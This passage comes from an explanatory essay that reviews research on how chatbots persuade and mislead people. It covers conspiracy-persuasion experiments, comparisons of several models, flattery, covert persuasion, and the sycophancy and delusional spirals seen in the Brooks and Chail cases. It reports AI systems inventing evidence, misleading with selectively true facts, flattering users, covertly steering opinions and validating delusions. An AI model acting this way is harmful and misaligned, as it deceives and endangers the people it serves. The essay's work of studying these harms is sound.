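The instruction worked partly by making the chatbot less likely to defend the theory when told to. In about 15% of these conversations, the chatbot didn't defend it, and often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, it must have risen by an average of just under 8 points to produce the overall average rise of 4.55. So a little over half of the drop in effectiveness came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't defend the theory.

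A rise of nearly 8 points is still substantial for a chatbot that was mostly telling the truth. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A chatbot defending the chemtrail theory could truthfully say that governments have sprayed chemicals into clouds to make rain, and that the US Army secretly sprayed American cities in the 1950s to study how germ weapons would spread. Neither fact is evidence that airliners are spraying people today. A listener who doesn't allow for how the chatbot chose its facts is like the policy makers who saw only the studies the tobacco industry favoured.

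Paltering probably doesn't explain the whole rise in belief, since about 6% of the chatbot's claims were still false. But belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. These figures don't isolate the effect of paltering, because the chatbot may have been most accurate when defending the more plausible theories. However, they show that people can be misled without many outright falsehoods.

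A program that fact-checks each sentence separately would pass both statements about spraying. Some researchers have therefore begun to study misleading AI output separately from false output. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering as a separate category, alongside empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, and *JANUS* (2026) tests how much AI models distort messages built from facts when they have a goal.

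### Four models with the same instructions

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four of the most advanced models of the time permission to invent evidence again and left each developer's safeguards in place. The results when the instructions were to argue for the conspiracy varied widely:

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
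| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

The first three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when they argued against the theories. Both effects were generally larger than GPT-4o's. The conversations were also longer, and the chatbots wrote about 2,580 words on average.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so the people the researchers had tried to mislead ended up with more accurate beliefs. Its developer had evidently made it much harder to use for this purpose while leaving it able to discuss conspiracy theories. But the result is little evidence of how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if someone removed its safeguards, and a person who wanted to mislead people could have used one of the other three models.

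The share of Gemini's claims that were false was more than twice Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief in the conspiracy theories less. This suggests that making false claims is not enough to make a model persuasive. It doesn't prove that false claims are useless for persuasion, because the models differed in many other ways.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts, and the case against a conspiracy theory affected what they were willing to post much more than the case for it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for it, the share willing to post in its favour rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

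Costello and colleagues think that people are more cautious in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This would explain why chatbots that argued against a theory made people less willing to promote it even when their private belief hadn't changed. But participants were not very cautious at first. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 points, so at least 24% had been willing to promote a theory they had just called uncertain. The conversation may have reminded them that other people could challenge what they wrote.

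If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs created by chatbots will spread less than one might fear. But nobody published these posts, and a belief can do harm without being shared. For example, a woman who believes that a vaccine contains a tracking chip can refuse it without telling anyone why.

### Many claims, and less accurate ones

Other experiments help explain why the chatbots were so persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Of the strategies the models tried, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Tailoring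 the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion, but the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, but its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

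The false claims could have caused the extra persuasion, or they could be a side effect of producing so many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, which suggests a side effect, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction had a much bigger effect on the share of false claims, and it weakened the case for conspiracy theories even when the chatbot did argue for them.

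Both results may be right. Most political questions have plenty of facts on either side, so an advocate gains little by inventing claims. Facts that support a conspiracy theory are harder to find, so a chatbot that can't invent claims soon has less to say.

People seem to rarely notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. Another set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A friendly manner may make matters worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more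 when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

Chatbots that argue persuasively for conspiracy theories are a problem for the theory of epistemic vigilance, which says that people accept surprising claims only when someone gives them good reasons. A chatbot can produce what look like good reasons faster than anyone can check them.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

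Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran these experiments to compare AI with skilled people. Persuaders tried to change British people's views on government policies in typed conversations, and the listeners didn't know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models moved them by 13 to 14 points. Coaching raised the debaters' effect to only 9.7 points, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

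The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Making more claims might work because their effects add up, or because one of them is more likely to appeal to the listener. People might also treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

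Most policy opinions are neither true nor false, so these results don't show whether AI is better than people at spreading falsehoods. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested that with a quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and participants earned money for choosing the right one. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

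| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at convincing people, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was also better than humans at arguing for wrong answers, but not significantly better at arguing for right ones. The human persuaders were not experts and wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

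Whether these figures show a truth advantage depends on the measure. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points and lowered it by 15, which suggests none. But only 30 people in 100 would have been wrong without help, and Claude corrected 12 of them (about 40%). It misled 15 of the 70 who would have been right (about 21%). By this measure, people who would have been right were about half as likely to change their answer as people who would have been wrong.

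One likely reason is that people with correct beliefs more often know why they are correct. This would fit the results of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated advice in which persuaders had a truth advantage only when the listener was already very confident. The conspiracy experiments excluded confident people, which may be why they found no truth advantage on average.

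### Whether a chatbot could make people believe anything

The conspiracy experiments are evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a suspicion, which is much easier than creating a conviction from nothing. Participants chose theories they already half believed, and the chatbot first read their reasons for believing them. Nobody tried to persuade participants of a theory they found ridiculous, so the results don't prove that AI can make anyone believe anything.

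The average change was also modest. In the first experiment, belief rose from about 55 to 69, still below the 75 that meant "probably true" on the similar scale in the 2024 study. Some people's beliefs changed much more.

People with firmer views may also be vulnerable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human persuader. A policy preference may be easier to change than a belief about whether the moon landings happened, since a person can change her mind about a tax without deciding that thousands of people lied to her. No comparable experiment has tried to persuade people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory to believe it.

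The experiments also measured belief within minutes, and the corrections made it impossible to test later whether the effect had lasted. The best available evidence on how long it would last comes from studies of political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. If beliefs about conspiracies faded at the same rate, a rise of 13.6 points would shrink to about 5 or 6 points after a month and 2 points after five to ten months.

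The effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory might fade at different rates. In the 2024 study, the fall in conspiracy belief persisted almost unchanged for two months. People who have dropped a false theory will probably keep meeting evidence that supports their new view, whereas people who have just adopted one may run into objections. If so, truth's advantage would grow with time, and a survey straight after the conversation would miss this. But someone who has adopted a theory may also look for websites and friends who agree with it.

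Some participants may also have moved the slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that this does not easily explain effects that last for months. Their argument holds for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the 11 points that disappeared could have reflected politeness, forgetting, or a real change of mind that later arguments reversed. The quiz is better evidence because participants lost money for wrong answers, and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Politeness is unlikely to explain much of that drop, although people can choose a quiz answer without strongly believing it.

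Persuaders outside a laboratory also have to get people to listen. Most participants in these studies were paid to take part, and without pay many would presumably have ignored a stranger's chatbot that brought up chemtrails. A chatbot that people already use for homework or recipes wouldn't have this problem.

Costello and colleagues examined which kinds of people were easiest to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference, and education made only a small one. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent AI users often changed theirs less. Frequent users may have learned that chatbots make mistakes, but the experiments can't confirm this because the researchers only measured how often people used AI and didn't vary it.

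## Chatbots that mislead over many conversations

In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users tended to be harder to persuade. Repeated contact might protect people, since one of the checks Mercier describes is whether a speaker has been right before. It might also make them less cautious, especially if they rarely find out when a chatbot has misled them.

### Advisers with a track record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn which AI advisers to trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. OpenAI's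 GPT-4.5 played the adviser in the first three experiments and was allowed to lie.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly chose which students would learn the answers. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

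| Students | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, told the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the answers trusted the good adviser much more than the bad one. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

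Everyone in that group who followed the adviser gave up a correct answer, so the 67% doesn't reflect good judgment. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to one that had told the truth four times and then lied. A persuader could exploit this by being honest about whatever people can check. Marta's manager, for example, might tell the truth about wages and shift times and lie only about the solvent.

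The students who got no feedback also had little evidence of whether their adviser was reliable. They had answered their first four questions confidently, getting two right and two wrong. An adviser that was always right would agree with them twice and disagree twice, and so would one that was always wrong. The students could tell the two apart only by the quality of the arguments. In ordinary life, people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time, so people would notice sooner that a chatbot was misleading them if it kept contradicting those beliefs.

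The students could tell, to some extent, when the adviser was wrong. In the third experiment, when students without feedback disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had been told only falsehoods trusted the adviser no less on the fifth question. They seem to have kept some of their own answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. This fits poorly with the view that people keep track of who has misled them.

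Trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build gradually. Even after losing trust, people sometimes followed the advice. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer, though they had been so unsure of that question that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. Students also thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. Someone who thinks a chatbot's falsehoods are honest errors has no reason to suspect whoever wrote its instructions.

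### Human advisers, truth and flattery

The fourth experiment had 386 participants, recruited online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%. These figures overstate how often people changed their minds, because they include conversations where people agreed with the adviser from the start. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans 50%.

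All the participants in this experiment received feedback. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps a good record helped the human advisers less because they often gave bad reasons for right answers, as when one explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

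Human advisers succeeded much more often when they argued for the right answer (65%) than when they argued for the wrong one (33%). They did worst (26%) when they argued for a wrong answer after giving the right one themselves. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

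Across all four experiments, the AI's truth advantage grew with the listener's confidence. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for a listener who was 50% sure of her answer and 17 points for one who was 90% sure. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so the truth advantage will often be missing when they most need it.

The researchers also had an AI model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the best predictor of success. Other things being equal, an adviser with a 70% chance of persuading someone would have had about an 81% chance if it had flattered them too. Flattery in the adviser's first message also predicted success, even after accounting for how strongly the person had initially disagreed, so advisers weren't only complimenting people who had already given in. But the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery. Flattery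 can't be essential either, since GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

In these experiments, repeated contact meant five conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing for right answers. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has had more chances to catch its mistakes, but may also have grown fond of it.

### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

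A friendly style can raise trust from the first exchange, even when the chatbot is badly wrong. In *Chat but Verify*, the study behind this finding, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, McVerry reports. Each person chose one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

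Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, and others had a button for checking it, which only some of them were required to click. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. The people who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button probably caused only part of their drop in trust.

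Other research suggests that the people who most need to check a chatbot's answers are the least likely to. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm manner made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants always used the fact-checking tools and others never did, whatever the chatbot was like. Participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate.

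Even honest help may not teach people to spot falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and images were real or fake. Their performance improved by 21% on average while an AI system helped them. By the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items had dropped by 15.3%. They may have come to depend on the AI, though boredom could also have lowered their scores.

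### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could mislead its users more slowly, by having a chatbot slip an argument into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test this. They had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

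The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert campaign moved about 1 voter in 100, too few to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation moved 21 in 100.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This happened even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but their views shifted no more.

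The covert arguments were also short. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and they came while the person was trying to do something else. Their effect also had more time to fade, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had last heard a covert argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who gave the chatbot an opportunity to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. People who have just heard an open argument can also guess what the researchers hope to see, which might have inflated the open conversation's effect.

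Jones and colleagues studied people considering a question with an adviser who discussed only that question, while Velez and colleagues studied people who had come for help with something else. The results are compatible if chatbots persuade mainly when people are focused on the subject, and they suggest that a covert campaign would be a weak way to sway an election. A more forceful campaign might work better but would be easier to detect. Even the restrained campaign tested by Velez and colleagues made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

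A person who brings up the subject himself every day is in much more danger, because he gives the chatbot the openings that the covert chatbot lacked.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days in 2025 talking with ChatGPT. He had no history of mental illness, but he came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break encryption and power a levitation beam. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported the case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next.

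According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, Brooks began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. He wanted to call one of his ideas, about numbers and time, "temporal math", but a similar name was taken, so he asked the chatbot for help. They settled on "chronoarithmics", which Futurism reports ChatGPT praised for its "strong, clear identity". ChatGPT then offered to start setting out the core principles of the theory, which did not yet contain anything a mathematician could check.

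Over the following days, ChatGPT kept telling Brooks that the work was groundbreaking. He had doubts and asked more than 50 times for an honest assessment. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He also asked whether it was just hyping him up, and it reassured him again. He became convinced that he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies. His work, health and family life suffered.

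He finally stopped believing this after he described his theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He went back to ChatGPT and told it, "You literally convinced me I was some sort of genius."

Brooks almost certainly believed the theory, at least for a time. Nobody was threatening him or waiting for him to agree, and he acted on the belief to his own detriment. He also checked it, as most people would advise, but with the chatbot that had misled him. Fifty reassurances from one chatbot in one long exchange are not fifty independent opinions, just as fifteen people copying the first speaker are little better evidence than one. Gemini was a more independent source because it had not spent three weeks building the theory with him.

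The transcript ran to about a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of it by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. Nobody has a comparably complete record of Peter Reilly's interrogation or of the Chinese prisons. But the transcript can't show what Brooks would have come to believe if ChatGPT had been less encouraging.

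Brooks later helped found a support group for people with similar experiences. According to Michigan Public (2026), James, one of the group's moderators, was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the Times. He recognized his own story a few paragraphs in. Perhaps reading about someone else's mistake let him judge the pattern without first giving up his own belief.

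### How a rational user could go wrong

Many people blame such cases on sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot would mislead even someone who reasoned perfectly.

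Their model has a user who is unsure whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. She starts at 50%. In each round of conversation:

1. She voices an opinion, which she picks at random according to her credence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
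3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, and may make it up.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so if the claim is true, she needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure that it is false. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Very few users became that sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a completely sycophantic one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten did measurable harm.

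The chatbot in this model supports the opinion the user voices and isn't designed to promote any particular belief. If she happens to voice a doubt, the chatbot's support makes her more doubtful, so she voices the doubt more often. When the researchers tested a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, it misled fewer people.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem. If she says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot will give her misleading evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If she says they are safe, it will do so only when both pieces mislead, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, a chatbot that always picks the true evidence that best fits what she says will, on average, push her further from the truth.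 Starting from 50%, she passes that point after receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones. The tobacco industry also selected real studies, but the chatbot chooses which side to support based on what she says.

Warning her also helps. In a version where she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much, she becomes certain of a falsehood far less often, and she can recognize a very sycophantic chatbot. But moderate sycophancy still makes false certainty more common than it would be with an impartial chatbot, and she has more trouble detecting a chatbot that selects true facts than one that makes things up. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to think he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of flattery and carried on anyway.

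However, the harm to a warned user is small. If her picture of the chatbot is right, she should be wrong only about once in 100 times that she is 99% sure. Her chance of becoming that sure of a falsehood is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that tiny rates matter when a billion people use chatbots. That is fair, but the paper's more dramatic results come from users who don't know that chatbots flatter people.

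Several of the model's assumptions make spirals easier. The user has no friends, books or other chatbots to consult. She also starts out undecided, whereas most people would think it very unlikely that they had discovered a levitation beam. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 would need a surplus of 35 misleading reports instead of 12, and would almost never voice the idea, so the chatbot would rarely get the chance to support it. The model explains how a suspicion could grow into a conviction better than it explains where the suspicion came from. It leaves out the chatbot's role in creating ideas, and ChatGPT probably helped to create Brooks's idea as well as endorsing it.

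### Beliefs built by two parties

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that a user and a chatbot can build a delusion together, and she thinks it is misleading to picture the chatbot as handing false beliefs to the user.

Osler starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can spread beyond the brain to notebooks, phones and other people. In a well-known example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with Alzheimer's disease called Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory. If Otto relied on a chatbot that invented a favourite museum for him, Osler would say that his process of remembering had gone wrong, not just that he had received a false answer.

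Chatbots also resemble another person. People often check their sense of reality with others, for example by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A chatbot can seem to offer this kind of confirmation, but it usually starts from the user's account. If a user says her mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, the chatbot may suggest hiring a lawyer without asking whether the vault exists.

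Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a type of villain from *Star Wars*. He had spent weeks discussing his plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot from the company Replika. Unlike a diary, Sarai could respond, and it told him that it was impressed, that the plan was "very wise" and that he was well trained.

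Doctors judged that Chail had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler speculates that Sarai's approval made Chail's delusion feel like part of a shared world, and so made him more willing to act on it. One case can't show this, since some people with delusions act on them without encouragement.

One can accept most of Osler's account without agreeing that a delusion can be partly located in a chatbot. One could say instead that Chail held the belief and Sarai helped to sustain it. Osler thinks much of her argument would still hold. Her account is most useful for explaining why Brooks's 50 checks failed. He treated ChatGPT as a second person who could see the same mathematics, but most of the information it had was what the two of them had already written. Schein thought cellmates sustained a prisoner's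 new beliefs in a similar way, though Brooks, unlike a prisoner, was free to leave.

### How often it happens, and to whom

Nobody knows how many people have developed delusions through chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote. That is certainly an undercount, because it includes only cases that people recognized and reported, but nobody has shown that a chatbot caused every one of them. A review led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin found 17 detailed cases in news articles from April to June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). In some of them, harmless practical use grew into a consuming fixation.

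The largest estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate includes everyone who showed these signs, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so many ChatGPT users would have psychosis even if the product caused none of it. The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI can detect such signs. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

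Researchers also disagree about the cause. A chatbot might produce a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen one that had already begun. Or people who are becoming ill might spend more and more time with a chatbot, as others have with the radio or the Bible, in which case the long conversations are partly a symptom. Different explanations can be true of different people, and more than one can apply to the same person.

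The strongest evidence is that chatbots can make existing problems worse. According to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, Morrin's review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* concluded that they might validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's agreeableness and a user's biases reinforce each other while the user withdraws from other people. The users often think they have had a revelation, or that the machine is divine or in love with them. Morrin considers these themes much older than chatbots, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

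Cases like those of Brooks and Torres are the main evidence that healthy people are at risk, since neither had a history of mental illness. But a first episode of psychosis always happens to someone without a history of it, so the lack of a history doesn't prove that they weren't vulnerable. Torres was also taking ketamine and increased his dose on the chatbot's advice.

It is also unclear whether Brooks was ill. A clinical delusion persists despite clear evidence against it, but Brooks kept asking whether he was wrong and gave up his theory when an outside source contradicted it. He may have been more like a fraud victim than someone with psychosis, which would make his history of good mental health less surprising and his case more worrying for everyone else.

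Transcripts can help show what chatbots do in such conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can show how spirals unfold but not how often long conversations lead to them. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that safety tests should use long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, because collections of ordinary chats miss the relevant behaviour.

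Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they could learn a lot from changes that companies make anyway. When a developer makes a chatbot much less sycophantic, new cases of delusion among its heavy users should fall if sycophancy is an important cause. If instead people who are already becoming ill are drawn to chatbots, the number of new cases should stay about the same. The companies hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

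## Who is held responsible for a false belief

Even if a company's records proved that its chatbot causes delusions, someone would still have to decide how to divide the blame between the company and the user. Most people make such judgments without a theory, and their judgments probably depend partly on whether they think the believer had a choice.

### Whether people think belief is a choice

In 1998, President Clinton's chief of staff, Erskine Bowles, told a grand jury that Clinton had personally denied an affair to him. He added, "if I didn't believe him, I couldn't stay. So I believe him."

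In *Choosing and Refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) based an experiment on this remark. In their story, a governor tells his staff that anyone who stays in his administration must believe a certain bill will pass. His chief of staff, Mrs Platters, wants to keep her job, so she thinks to herself that she chooses to believe it. The 33 Americans who read this version mostly agreed that she can choose to believe it, with an average answer of 5.58 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were divided on whether she now believed it because of her choice. The average answer to that question was not reliably above the midpoint, and the most common answers were "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree".

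Readers may have suspected that someone in her position would only outwardly go along with the governor. In a second story, nobody threatened her. She heard on the radio that people are happier if they expect humans to discover intelligent aliens, and chose to believe that they would. This time the average rating was 6.0 for whether she could choose the belief and 4.97, clearly above the midpoint, for whether she then held it. The stories differed in other ways too, so the missing threat may not explain the change.

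In a later experiment, a man planning an outdoor party announces that he chooses or refuses to believe it will rain. People thought he believed it would rain if he chose to, even when the forecast gave a 5% chance of rain (5.63), and that he didn't if he refused to, even when the chance was 95% (2.54). His announcement affected their answers far more than the forecast did.

Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is at least conceivable and probably happens. Other philosophers, replying with their own survey data, found that people are especially ready to say someone "chose" a belief when they also hold her responsible for it. The same is true of things other than beliefs. "She chose to believe it" may therefore partly mean "it's her own fault". These philosophers also argue that the dispute is about a technical idea, forming a belief directly by intending to, and that a survey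 of people who have never considered this idea can't settle the dispute.

One of the original experiments supports the reply. When a character chose only to "accept" a claim, 41 of 61 people still ticked a box saying he believed it. Answers from people who use the words this loosely are weak evidence about what the mind can do. But jurors, friends and relatives use the words in the same way, so the findings still matter for blame. Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin reported in 2020 that people also attribute more control over beliefs to others than to themselves. Observers may therefore think Marta could simply have refused to believe her manager, while remembering their own mistakes as things they couldn't help.

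### Blaming people who were deceived

Families, friends and professionals blame victims of online fraud, and victims often blame themselves, according to *Why do fraud victims get blamed?* (2022). Others commonly see them as stupid, gullible and undeserving of justice. In a 2015 survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, an American group that studies investment fraud, nearly half of victims blamed themselves.

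*Why do fraud victims get blamed?* proposes, following the psychologist Melvin Lerner, that people blame victims because they want to believe that the world is just. An innocent victim threatens this belief, so they look for a reason why the victim deserved it. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) provides some support. Participants rarely blamed a victim when asked directly, but they attributed more of the suffering to things the victim could have controlled when the victim's story posed a greater threat to this belief. The experiments were about victims in general, so they are only indirect evidence about people who fall for lies.

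The anthropologist Pascal Boyer rejects this explanation. In WashU's *Why do we blame the victim?*, he says that people in most places think the world is deeply unfair, and that they look for fault in each victim separately. If people hear that someone was burned in a kitchen fire, for example, one of them will soon suggest that the victim must have been doing something stupid.

It is unusually easy to find fault with the victim of a deception. The victim nearly always had a chance to check the claim, and the warning signs seem obvious to an observer who already knows it was false. Someone reading about Allan Brooks, for example, is told at the start that his mathematics was worthless, which Brooks had to work out for himself.

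### Blaming the believer, the persuader or both

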